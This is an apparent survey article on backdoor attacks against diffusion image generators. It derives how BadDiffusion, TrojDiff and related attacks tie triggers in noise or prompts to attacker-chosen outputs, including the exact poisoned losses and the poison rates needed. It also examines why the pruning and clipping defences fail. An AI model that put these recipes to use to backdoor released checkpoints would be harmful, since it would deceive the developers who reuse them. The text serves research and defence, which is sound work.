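# Backdoor attacks on diffusion models: from BadDiffusion to several backdoors in one model

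## Diffusion models, backdoors and the order in which the attacks appeared

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, and sometimes sound or text, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, turns written prompts into pictures this way. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into such a model. The model generates normal images unless the input contains a chosen *trigger*, which may be a pattern, a character, a word or a phrase. The trigger makes the model produce the attacker's *target*, which may be one fixed picture, a class of pictures, an object, a style or a concept.

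Training a diffusion model from scratch takes huge datasets and a great deal of computing, so many developers download trained weights (a *checkpoint*) from a site like Hugging Face and adapt them. Backdoors are dangerous because these developers can't easily see what else the previous owner trained the model to do. Researchers started publishing backdoor attacks on diffusion models in late 2022, mostly with one backdoor per model. Since 2025 some have studied models with several backdoors, which tend to interfere with one another and make the ordinary images worse too.

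### From noise to image and back

The standard recipe is that of Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), usually shortened to DDPM. It begins by ruining images. Take a real image x_0 and add a little Gaussian noise to it, then a little more, T times over. T was 1,000 in the original work, according to a survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*. A schedule of small numbers β_1, …, β_T fixes how much noise each step adds. With α_t = 1 − β_t, one step of this *forward process* is

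x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian. Sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian, so all the steps up to t collapse into a single formula:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,  with ᾱ_t = α_1 · α_2 · … · α_t

The number ᾱ_t starts close to 1 and falls almost to 0. When it equals 0.25, x_t is 0.5 times the image plus about 0.87 times the noise. By step T, practically nothing of the image remains. The earliest attacks on generators that take no prompt all change this formula for the poisoned samples.

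The *denoising network*, usually of a type called a U-Net, receives x_t and the step number t and estimates the noise in the image. If ε_θ stands for the network and θ for its weights, training minimises

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. The loss contains no label, and it contains no pairing of a particular input with a particular finished image. This turns out to matter a good deal for anyone who wants to plant a backdoor.

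To generate an image, one starts from pure noise x_T and works backwards. A *sampler* is the procedure that turns the network's noise predictions into an image, step by step. The DDPM sampler computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t · z

where z is new Gaussian noise and σ_t² = (1 − α_t)(1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t). An appendix to *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) gives a reading of this step that is easier to keep in mind. The noise prediction implies a guess at the finished image x_0, and the sampler then draws a slightly less noisy x_{t−1} that fits both the guess and the current x_t. At the last step it adds no noise.

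A sampler that adds fresh noise during sampling, as this one does, follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and can turn the same starting noise into different images. A deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and adds no further noise, so it always turns the same starting noise into the same image.

### The parts of a text-to-image system

The model described so far is *unconditional*, meaning it generates images that resemble its training set but users can't request a particular one. A text-to-image system lets users describe the image they want in a prompt. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules, a useful division because it also shows where a backdoor can be placed.

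The *text encoder* turns a prompt into a list of vectors, c. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads them to a fixed length before computing the vectors (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, *Rickrolling the Artist*, 2022).

The image encoder compresses a full-size picture into a much smaller array of numbers, the *latent* z, and the decoder turns a latent back into a picture. All the noising and denoising takes place on latents, which saves a lot of computing. The decoder is used only at the end, to turn the clean latent into a picture.

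The denoising network does the same job as before, but it now receives the prompt vectors c as well as the noisy latent z_t and the step t. Its loss becomes E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖² ]. The text enters through *cross-attention* layers, which weigh the vectors of the prompt's tokens at each position in the latent and mix them into the features there, so that the word "dog" can shape the region where the dog will be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, consider this tight coupling a weakness because a small disturbance in the link between words and image regions can spread through the whole generation.

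When Stable Diffusion generates, the network in fact makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · [ ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) ],  with s ≥ 1

A larger guidance scale s strengthens the prompt's influence on the image, including the influence of any trigger in the prompt.

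### From classifiers to generators

Research on backdoors began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) observed that many people outsource the training of their networks or start from a pre-trained one. They built a handwritten-digit classifier that did very well on the user's training and validation samples but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. The usual method since then, as summarised in *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), is to put a trigger on a few training images and relabel them as the target class. The classifier learns the correlation and then assigns that class to any image with the trigger.

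A generator has no label for an attacker to flip. In the DDPM loss, the image is only something to add noise to, and the noise is independent of the image. Suppose an attacker adds a thousand copies of one cartoon to the training set of an unconditional model. The model will then sometimes produce that cartoon, but no trigger will make it do so, because training did not link the cartoon to any particular starting noise. To create that link, the attacker has to change the noising process so that the target image ends up in noise that contains the trigger. Chen and colleagues also note a smaller practical difficulty. The model is designed for inputs roughly between −1 and 1, and simply adding a pattern to the noise shifts that range.

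Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) argue more bluntly in *VillanDiffusion* that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, because these models learn the *score function* of the data (the gradient of its log-density, roughly the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable) rather than the distribution itself. This explanation seems a little hasty. A model that learns the score of a poisoned dataset will still sample from the poisoned dataset, but it lacks the connection to a trigger. In a text-to-image system, the caption can supply that connection, since it plays much the same role as a label.

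An attacker also has a wider choice of targets with a generator than with a classifier, which can only give a wrong answer from a fixed list of classes. Chen and colleagues defined three kinds of target for a generator: a class of images the model already knows, a class from outside its training data, and one specific image. The choice is wider still for text-to-image models. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs nine attacks under common conditions, lists five targets: a fixed image, a patch pasted into the picture, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. For the last four, the attacker also has to make sure the model still follows the rest of the user's prompt.

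### What the attacker controls and what the user checks

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced the BadDiffusion attack and the scenario that much of the later work has kept. The attacker trains a diffusion model or fine-tunes somebody else's clean one, controlling the data, the loss and the settings, and then publishes the weights. The user downloads them, generates a batch of images, computes a standard quality score and keeps the model if the score is about as good as advertised. No input in that test contains the trigger, so a backdoor that doesn't affect normal generation will pass, however carefully the user measures.

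Papers vary the attacker's powers around this core:

- In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues give the user part of the clean training data for the check and leave the attacker no control over the sampler.
- Chen and colleagues allow their attacker to design a special sampling procedure for triggered noise, which is a considerably stronger assumption.
- Struppek and colleagues need less access than anyone else here. Their attacker has a clean text encoder and some ordinary English text, and never touches the victim's image generator.
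- Zhai and colleagues add the case of a victim who pays an outside firm to do the training.
- Wang and colleagues suppose several contributors who modify the same checkpoint one after another without coordinating.

Somebody also has to put the trigger into the input. For prompts, Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool could offer to improve the user's wording and insert the trigger. It is less clear how a trigger would get into the starting noise, which most users never see or choose. However, the BadDiffusion scenario includes models that restore or fill in damaged pictures, and their starting image can come from outside.

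An attacker who can only plant samples in a dataset is much weaker than any of these. They cannot change the loss, the noising process or the training run, and must rely on ordinary training to implant the backdoor. Chen and colleagues motivate TrojDiff with the risk of training data from untrusted open sources, but their attacker also defines the noising process and runs the training, so their results do not measure that risk. The benchmark of Lin and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. They compared BiBadDiff, a BadNets-style attack that poisons only a small part of the dataset, with an attack by Zhai and colleagues that controls the training loss and makes the model paste a patch into its images. The data-only attack succeeded on 34.1% of triggered prompts and the other on 99.6%. The data-only attack also left the model's normal images far worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that their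 test partly explains its poor performance, since the original experiments used short template captions like "a photo of a dog" and the benchmark used fuller descriptions. On this evidence, data-only poisoning of text-to-image models is possible but weak, and its effectiveness can't be reliably inferred from attacks that control training.

### How researchers score an attack

Nearly all of this work uses the terms *utility*, for how well the backdoored model performs on inputs without a trigger, and *specificity*, for how reliably a triggered input produces the target. Papers also report the *poison rate*, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered.

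The usual measure of utility is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pre-trained image network converts a large set of generated images and a set of real ones into feature vectors, and the FID is a distance between the two sets, computed from their means and covariances. A lower FID is better, but its value depends on the dataset and the model's training history. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the clean pre-trained DDPM that Chen and colleagues started from had an FID of 3.18. Fine-tuning it further without a backdoor raised the FID to 4.60. Comparing a backdoored, fine-tuned model with the original would therefore attribute damage from fine-tuning to the backdoor.

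When the target is one fixed image, specificity is easy to measure with the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of the output and those of the target. MSE doesn't work when the target is "any cat", because two good pictures of cats share few pixels. For such targets, papers use the *CLIP score*, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for a text. Lin and colleagues compute it against the target text when the prompt contains the trigger, and against the original prompt when it doesn't.

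Papers most readily quote the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered inputs whose output counts as the target. The rate depends on how that is judged. Chen and colleagues used a classifier, and Zhai and colleagues trained a separate one for each of their three kinds of target. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate describes a generator well, because a trigger's effect on a picture is more a matter of quality than of yes or no, so they began with a measure on the text embeddings instead.

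Their doubt looks justified. Lin and colleagues tested attacks that replace a dog with a cat and judged the outputs twice, once with a standard image classifier and once by asking GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, about them. They also recorded how much of the rest of the prompt still appeared in the outputs.

| Attack (dog → cat) | ASR, classifier | ASR, GPT-4o | Rest of prompt preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
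| Rickrolling, fixed target prompt | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| BadT2I, object replacement | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |

The second attack's success rate varies by more than fifteen points depending on the judge, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same test. Even then, they leave out part of what an attacker would care about. The first attack scores nearly perfectly except in the last column, because it replaces the user's prompt with its own.

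### The order of publication

The dates below are when each paper first appeared as a preprint; several were later published at conferences. BadT2I is the attack by Zhai and colleagues. MixBridge, by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), attacks models that start from an input image, for example to sharpen it or fill in a gap.

| First posted | Attack | Authors | Kind of model | Where the trigger goes | What the attacker alters |
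|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Rickrolling | Struppek and colleagues | text-to-image | prompt | text encoder |
| December 2022 | BadDiffusion | Chou and colleagues | unconditional | starting noise | denoising network |
| March 2023 | TrojDiff | Chen and colleagues | unconditional | starting noise | denoising network |
| May 2023 | BadT2I | Zhai and colleagues | text-to-image | prompt | denoising network |
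| June 2023 | VillanDiffusion | Chou and colleagues | both | starting noise or prompt | denoising network |
| May 2025 | MixBridge | Qin and colleagues | image-to-image | input image | several networks merged into one |
| May 2026 | Hydra | Wang and colleagues | text-to-image | prompt | text encoder and denoising network |

Struppek and colleagues posted their attack on the text encoder a month before BadDiffusion, which cites it. Moving from simple unconditional generators to text-to-image systems works well enough as an order of ideas, but it doesn't quite match the order in which the attacks appeared.

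Two groups claimed to be first. Chou and colleagues called BadDiffusion the first study of diffusion models' exposure to backdoors. They set the earlier attack aside because it changes only the encoder and leaves the diffusion model clean, which is a fair distinction if "diffusion model" means the denoising network. Three months later, Chen and colleagues proposed "the first Trojan attack on diffusion models" and wrote that no existing work had explored the security of these models. Both papers appeared at CVPR 2023, so the two groups were probably working in parallel. Zhai and colleagues credited them jointly.

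Zhai and colleagues then presented BadT2I as the first systematic investigation of backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models. They knew of the Rickrolling attack, but argued that tampering with the encoder doesn't affect the diffusion process and can alter the images only to a limited extent. The dog-and-cat figures make the second point hard to accept as stated, because the encoder attack produced the cat far more often than BadT2I did, though it lost nearly everything else in the prompt. A month after BadT2I, Chou and colleagues presented VillanDiffusion as the first demonstration that a text-to-image model can carry a prompt-triggered backdoor with its text encoder untouched. That claim fails on the preprint dates, because BadT2I had already trained its backdoors into the denoising network.

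The two latest papers base their claims to novelty on the number of backdoors or attackers. Qin and colleagues write that earlier studies of diffusion models considered only a single backdoor. Wang and colleagues write that earlier text-to-image attacks generally assumed a single attacker and a model that nobody modifies after release. The claim about attackers is safer than the one about backdoors, because Struppek and colleagues had already defined their adversary's goal in November 2022 as a text encoder with "one or more backdoors injected".

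## BadDiffusion: tying a pattern in the starting noise to a fixed image

BadDiffusion puts its trigger in the image or noise that an unconditional model starts from. Chou and colleagues chose a small pattern as the trigger, such as a grey square or a pair of glasses, and one picture as the target, such as a cat.

During training, the attacker changes how noise is added to some samples and what the network should predict for them. The network's architecture and the sampler stay the same.

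### A second noising process

For each poisoned sample, the attacker takes an ordinary training image x and pastes the trigger g over part of it:

r = M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x

M is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger is and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a dataset of photographs, r is a photograph with a grey square or a stop sign pasted on it.

The ordinary forward process fades an image into pure noise. For poisoned samples, BadDiffusion fades the target x'_0 into noise centred on r:

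x'_t = √ᾱ_t · x'_0 + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The noise has the same weight as in a clean model. The weights of the target and r always add up to 1, so r's weight grows as the target's shrinks. By the last step almost nothing of the target is left, and x'_T is the stamped photograph plus Gaussian noise at full weight. A network that learns to reverse this process will therefore turn noise containing the trigger into the target.

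This looks like a new kind of diffusion, but it is the old kind in a different place. Subtract r from both sides:

x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t · (x'_0 − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

That is the standard DDPM formula, applied to the "image" x'_0 − r. The poisoned samples go through normal diffusion, except that the attacker has moved the origin from zero to r. Later work also uses the idea of an added offset. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) writes three backdoor attacks, including VillanDiffusion, as one forward process with different coefficients.

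The BadDiffusion attacker hands over only the weights. The victim runs a standard sampler that has no term for r, so the network's output has to make up for the shift. An attacker who could also rewrite the sampler would not need the network to do this. The sampler could subtract r from the starting noise, run the usual steps with a network trained on the shifted samples, and add r back at the end.

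### Making the standard sampler undo the shift

Since x'_t − r follows an ordinary diffusion, the ordinary sampling step is correct for it:

x'_{t−1} − r = (1/√α_t) · [ (x'_t − r) − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε ] + σ_t · z

Moving r to the right-hand side gives the step that x'_t itself should take:

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x'_t − (1 − √α_t) · r − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε ] + σ_t · z

The standard sampler computes everything in this line except the term with r. The attacker can't add the term to the sampler but can hide it in the noise prediction, which the sampler multiplies by (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) and subtracts. For the two steps to agree, the network has to output

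ε + k_t · r,  with k_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

Because 1 − α_t = (1 − √α_t)(1 + √α_t), the coefficient simplifies to

k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t)

Chou and colleagues derive the same term in a longer way, from the probability distribution of x'_{t−1} given x'_t and the target. The network must include part of the stamped photograph in its noise prediction, so that the sampler removes it. This is necessary because the sampler divides by √α_t at every step, which enlarges everything in x'_t, including r. Without the correction, a little too much of r would remain after each step, and later divisions would enlarge the excess.

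The table works this out for the usual linear schedule, in which β_t rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps.

| Step t | Weight of target in x'_t | Weight of r in x'_t | Weight of noise in x'_t | k_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.321 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.720 | 0.960 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

Sampling starts at the bottom of this table and moves up. The network has to add about half of r to its noise estimate in the first half of the process and almost nothing near the end, since x'_t is mostly the target by then. The trigger matters most at the start, when the noise is strongest and the pattern is hardest to make out.

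One line of the paper gives r a weight of √(1 − ᾱ_t) in x'_t, which would be 0.96 at step 500 instead of 0.72. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the paper's definition of the process, and the correction term above follows only from that definition.

### Two losses, one sampler

The training procedure is short. The attacker first sets part of the dataset aside as the poisoned set. Each training step then draws an image x from the whole dataset, a random step number t and fresh noise ε, and applies one of two losses:

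- If x is clean: ‖ ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t) ‖²
- If x is poisoned: ‖ ε + k_t · r − ε_θ(x'_t, t) ‖²

The clean loss is the DDPM loss. The poisoned loss changes both the network's noisy input image and its target output. An image in the poisoned set only supplies the background of r and is no longer an example of what to generate. At a poison rate of 90%, a dataset of 50,000 images therefore leaves 5,000 for learning normal generation.

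At generation time, the sampler runs the same steps with or without the trigger, and only the starting point differs. Clean samples start from Gaussian noise, x_T = ε, while triggered samples start from Gaussian noise with the trigger pattern g added, x_T = g + ε.

Training and generation differ slightly, because the trigger always sits on a photograph in training but only on noise at generation time. The network therefore has to learn to ignore the background. Training encourages this because the backgrounds vary from sample to sample while the trigger and target stay the same, and the results suggest that the network usually learned it.

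### Results on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images. They started from a public DDPM checkpoint released by Google and fine-tuned all its layers for 50 epochs (passes through the dataset). The two triggers were a grey square and a stop sign, each 14 × 14 pixels. The five targets were the trigger pattern in the same position, the same pattern moved up and to the left, a pattern in the corner, a shoe and a hat. Each backdoored model had one trigger and one target. For each combination, the researchers varied the poison rate from 5% to 90% and averaged three runs.

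They computed the FID from 10,000 images generated without the trigger, and the average MSE against the target from 10,000 generated with it. Three of the ten combinations show the range of outcomes:

| Poison rate | Square → same square: FID | MSE | Square → shoe: FID | MSE | Stop sign → shoe: FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean checkpoint) | 14.83 | 0.121 | 14.83 | 0.338 | 14.83 | 0.338 |
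| 5% | 9.09 | 0.0619 | 8.22 | 0.102 | 8.33 | 0.166 |
| 10% | 9.62 | 0.00611 | 8.41 | 0.00625 | 7.48 | 0.00361 |
| 20% | 11.36 | 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.13 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.10 | 2.30 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 17.63 | 4.10 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.42 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.69 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 52.92 | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.25 | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.54 | 2.39 × 10⁻⁶ |

At poison rates of 20% and above, the triggered outputs are practically copies of the target. The results for the fine-tuned models don't really support the paper's headline claim that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings. The paper also measures the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across the ten combinations, the average SSIM between output and target ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 at a 5% poison rate, and from 0.92 to 0.99 at 10%. If each output were either a copy of the target or unrelated to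 it, an SSIM of 0.3 would mean that roughly a third of the triggered noises produced the target. That is a guess, because the paper reports only averages and no success rate.

The claim is much better supported for models trained from scratch. Chou and colleagues also reset the network's weights and trained it for 400 epochs with the grey square as trigger. At a 5% poison rate, these models reproduced the corner pattern (MSE 4.63 × 10⁻⁵) and the hat (MSE 3.23 × 10⁻⁶) almost perfectly, while the fine-tuned models had MSEs of 0.0532 and 0.158 at the same rate. However, the models trained from scratch produced worse normal images, with FIDs of about 18, compared with 9.92 and 8.53 for the fine-tuned models.

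So why would the same poison rate work in one case and only half work in the other? Most of the difference seems to come down to how many poisoned samples the network processed in total. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes the count easy. All rows are for the grey square:

| Poison rate | Epochs | Poisoned samples processed | SSIM, corner pattern | SSIM, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
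| 5% | 50 | 125,000 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 50 | 250,000 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 30 | 300,000 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 400, from scratch | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model learns the backdoor after training on about 200,000 to 250,000 poisoned samples, whether they come from a high poison rate over a few epochs or a low rate over many. This pattern holds only roughly. Another table in the paper gives an SSIM of only 0.31 for the hat at 5% and 50 epochs, so models near the threshold evidently vary a lot. Still, a low poison rate is less reassuring to a defender than it seems, because an attacker who runs the training can always train for longer.

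The same counts also qualify the paper's claim that 10 epochs of fine-tuning can be enough. With half the dataset poisoned, 10 epochs implanted both backdoors. At 20%, the rate the paper mentions, the hat reached an SSIM of only 0.61. All of these short runs also made the ordinary images worse. The FID was 18.10 for the hat at 20% and 40.44 for the corner pattern at 50%, compared with 14.83 for the untouched checkpoint. A user who checked the FID might well have rejected those models.

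Chou and colleagues also varied the trigger size from 18 × 18 pixels down to 4 × 4. They do not give the poison rate, but the figures for the standard size match those for 5%. With the grey square as the trigger and the hat as the target, the MSE rose from 0.0133 for the largest square to 0.233 for the smallest, which is nearly the 0.241 of a model with no backdoor. This makes sense if the network has to detect the pattern under full-strength noise, since a larger pattern has more pixels over which to average out the noise. With the stop sign and the target that copies the trigger in place, SSIM fell from 0.70 at the largest size to 0.11 at the smallest, although the sizes in between followed no clear order. This does not fully support their description of the stop sign as unaffected by size.

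### Why the ordinary images sometimes improved

Most of the FIDs in the first results table are well below that of the clean checkpoint, which means the backdoored models are better at normal image generation. This is probably because the checkpoint was trained for 50 more epochs and apparently still had room to improve. At a poison rate of 5%, 95% of the samples are ordinary DDPM training on CIFAR-10, and the FID compares the generated images with those same training images.

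The FID figures during training fit this account. For the hat at a 20% poison rate, the FID was 18.10 after 10 epochs, 16.11 after 20, 15.09 after 30, 11.95 after 40 and 9.14 after 50. Fine-tuning made image quality worse at first, then better than it was before fine-tuning. The backdoor grew stronger throughout, so its strength had little to do with the changes in image quality.

The fair comparison is again with a model fine-tuned only on clean data. Chou and colleagues trained one for the same 50 epochs, but they report its FID as "about 28.59" while calling it better than the original's 14.83. Either the number or the claim must be wrong, so the most useful control in the study can't be used. The 14.83 is also uncertain, because when Chou and colleagues reprinted these results in *VillanDiffusion*, the clean baseline for the same sampler was between 11.16 and 11.56 in six of the ten combinations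 and 14.83 in the other four. Against the lower baseline, the grey square with its own copy as target gains almost nothing at a 20% poison rate, where its FID is 11.36.

High poison rates did reduce image quality in some combinations. With the grey square as trigger and one of the three simple patterns as target, the FID at a 90% poison rate was between 41 and 56. With the stop sign as trigger, it stayed at 8 or below for every target, even though only a tenth of the dataset still served as normal examples. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training collapse more easily and that colourful or complex targets protect against overfitting. The results are consistent with this, but two triggers and five targets are too few to establish a rule.

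### Glasses, a cat and larger pictures

Chou and colleagues repeated the attack on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits at 256 × 256 pixels. The trigger was a pair of glasses, placed where they would sit on a face, and the target was a picture of a cat. They fine-tuned another of Google's public checkpoints for 100 epochs.

| Poison rate | FID | MSE against the cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean checkpoint) | 8.43 | 0.385 |
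| 20% | 7.43 | 0.00326 |
| 30% | 7.25 | 0.000257 |
| 50% | 7.51 | 0.0000167 |

BadDiffusion concludes that 20% is enough, which is fair for the cat. A second pair, the grey square and the hat, still had an MSE of 0.0662 at 20%, down from 0.252, and needed 30% to reach 0.00105. These results come from single runs, whereas the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning experiments had three repetitions.

The glasses are also the more plausible trigger, because they could appear in a photograph that the model is asked to restore. In plain generation, the attacker would have to control the starting noise. Chou and colleagues tested restoration only on CIFAR-10 and with the stop sign. They had a model with a 10% poison rate restore 2,048 images that they had blurred with noise or from which they had cut out a line or a box. The model repaired the images without a stop sign and produced the target for those that had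 one.

The attacker also needs control of the training loss, because the term k_t · r exists only there. The experiments cover only two unconditional DDPMs that generate small or medium-sized images, each with a single fixed picture as its target. The loss does not restrict an attacker to one picture or one trigger, but Chou and colleagues did not test more. The correction term assumes a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and the attack largely failed on faster samplers that don't.

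### Two attempts at a defence

Chou and colleagues first tried adversarial neuron pruning, a method that Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang had developed for classifiers. It relies on the observation that a backdoored classifier tends to predict the attacker's class when its weights are perturbed in the right way. If a backdoored generator behaved similarly, a defender could reveal the hidden target by perturbing its weights.

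Chou and colleagues had to change the method to make it run on a DDPM. The original scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, which made the gradients explode, so they used absolute sizes and a different optimiser. The target did sometimes emerge. On a model with a 50% poison rate, at a learning rate of 0.0001, the MSE between the recovered picture and the true target fell from 0.035 after the first epoch to 0.013 after the third. In the fourth epoch it jumped to 0.106, the error for an entirely black picture, and stayed there. Doubling the learning rate gave worse results. On a model with a 5% poison rate, the error started at 0.114 and rose in every epoch. Chou and colleagues call the method unstable. A real defender would have more difficulty than they did, because without a copy of the target the defender can't calculate the error and use it to tell the third epoch from the fourth.

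They came across the second countermeasure by accident. At every step, *inference-time clipping* takes the finished image that the noise prediction implies and forces its pixels into the valid range, −1 to 1, before the sampler uses it:

x̃_0 = clip( (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t , [−1, 1] )

x_{t−1} = √α_t(1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t) · x_t + √ᾱ_{t−1} · β_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) · x̃_0 + σ_t · z

Without the clip, this is equivalent to the ordinary sampling step. Clipping mostly disabled the backdoor and barely changed normal generation. For the grey square and the hat at a 20% poison rate, clipping raised the MSE against the hat from 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.109, while the FID was 8.90 with clipping and 8.89 without. The protection was weaker for the corner pattern, particularly in heavily poisoned models. Clipping lowered the SSIM to 0.33 at a 20% poison rate but only to 0.59 at 70%, where the output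 still visibly resembled the target.

Chou and colleagues guess that clipping weakens the trigger and steers sampling back towards the clean process, and they leave the mechanism to later work. Their own equations go some way towards explaining it. Suppose the network has learned the poisoned loss perfectly and outputs ε + k_t · r. Put this into the formula for the implied image, and the result is the target plus a multiple of r:

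x'_0 + c_t · r,  with c_t = [ (1 − √ᾱ_t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · k_t ] / √ᾱ_t

On the linear schedule, c_t is about 77 at step 1,000, about 0.9 at step 500 and practically zero at step 100. Early in sampling, the backdoor therefore works only if the implied "image" has pixel values dozens of times outside the valid range. These values keep r in x'_t at the strength it had in training. Clipping removes them, so the trigger fades faster than it did in training. Clipping barely affects a clean model, which doesn't depend on such values because an average of valid images is itself valid.

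The clipping defence depends heavily on the particular attack and sampler. It works here because BadDiffusion's correction happens to push the implied image out of range, and Chou and colleagues warn that it probably wouldn't withstand an attacker who planned for it. *VillanDiffusion* later reported that clipping was much less effective. With most deterministic samplers, it spoiled the ordinary images and left the backdoor in place.

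## TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion: other targets, noise schedules and samplers

BadDiffusion's experiments used a single fixed image as the target, and its correction to the noise prediction suits only samplers that add fresh noise at every step. TrojDiff can make a model produce a whole class of images, but the attacker has to supply a special sampler. VillanDiffusion keeps the user's sampler and changes the training loss to match it.

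### TrojDiff's noising process

For a poisoned sample, Chen and colleagues replace the usual Gaussian noise with weaker noise plus a picture:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γε + μ),  with μ = (1 − γ)δ

Here x_0 is an image of the target, δ is the trigger scaled to values between −1 and 1, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of noise and trigger. By the last step the target has practically vanished, leaving x_T = γε + (1 − γ)δ. Because this is a weighted average, its values stay in roughly the range the network normally receives. BadDiffusion instead adds its trigger to full-strength noise.

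The matching single step is

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + m_t · μ + √(1 − α_t) · γε

There is a simple analytic solution for m_t. The weights of μ have to add up to √(1 − ᾱ_t) at step t and to √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) one step earlier, so m_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − √(α_t(1 − ᾱ_{t−1})). Chen and colleagues write that they could not find an analytic solution, and they compute m_t numerically.

The formula covers two kinds of trigger. A *blended* trigger is an image mixed into all of the starting noise. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty image with γ = 0.6, which gave a mix of 40% image and 60% noise. A *patch* trigger covers only a small area, and theirs was a white square in the bottom right corner. For this trigger, δ is an entirely white image and γ has a separate value for each pixel. It is 1 outside the square, where the noise stays normal, and 0.1 inside it.

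### Three kinds of target

The choice of x_0 determines what the backdoor produces. If x_0 is always the same picture, the model learns to turn triggered noise into that picture, as in BadDiffusion. Chen and colleagues used a picture of Mickey Mouse for this. If x_0 is drawn at random from a set of images, the model learns to generate new images like those in the set. They tested this with a class the model already knows and with one from outside the training data. The known class was horses for CIFAR-10 and, for the celebrity portraits of CelebA, smiling faces with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth. The outside class was the handwritten digit 8.

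In each training step of TrojDiff, the attacker adds noise to a batch of ordinary images in the standard way and to a batch of target images with the trigger, then trains on both together. When the target is a known class, the target images are the members of that class in the ordinary batch, used a second time. All the ordinary images therefore still serve as examples of normal generation, whereas in BadDiffusion the poisoned images no longer do. This probably helps explain why TrojDiff did so little damage to ordinary generation.

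### Why the trigger needs the attacker's sampler

TrojDiff uses the loss ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² for both clean and poisoned samples. BadDiffusion's network had to add part of the trigger to its noise estimate, but TrojDiff's network predicts only ε, and the sampler accounts for the trigger.

This is easiest to see with DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a sampler that, as Truong and colleagues explain, can skip steps and so generates faster than DDPM. In its deterministic form it estimates the finished image and then adds the predicted noise back at the next, lower level. TrojDiff's version is

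x̂_0 = [ x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε_θ + μ) ] / √ᾱ_t

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · (γ · ε_θ + μ)

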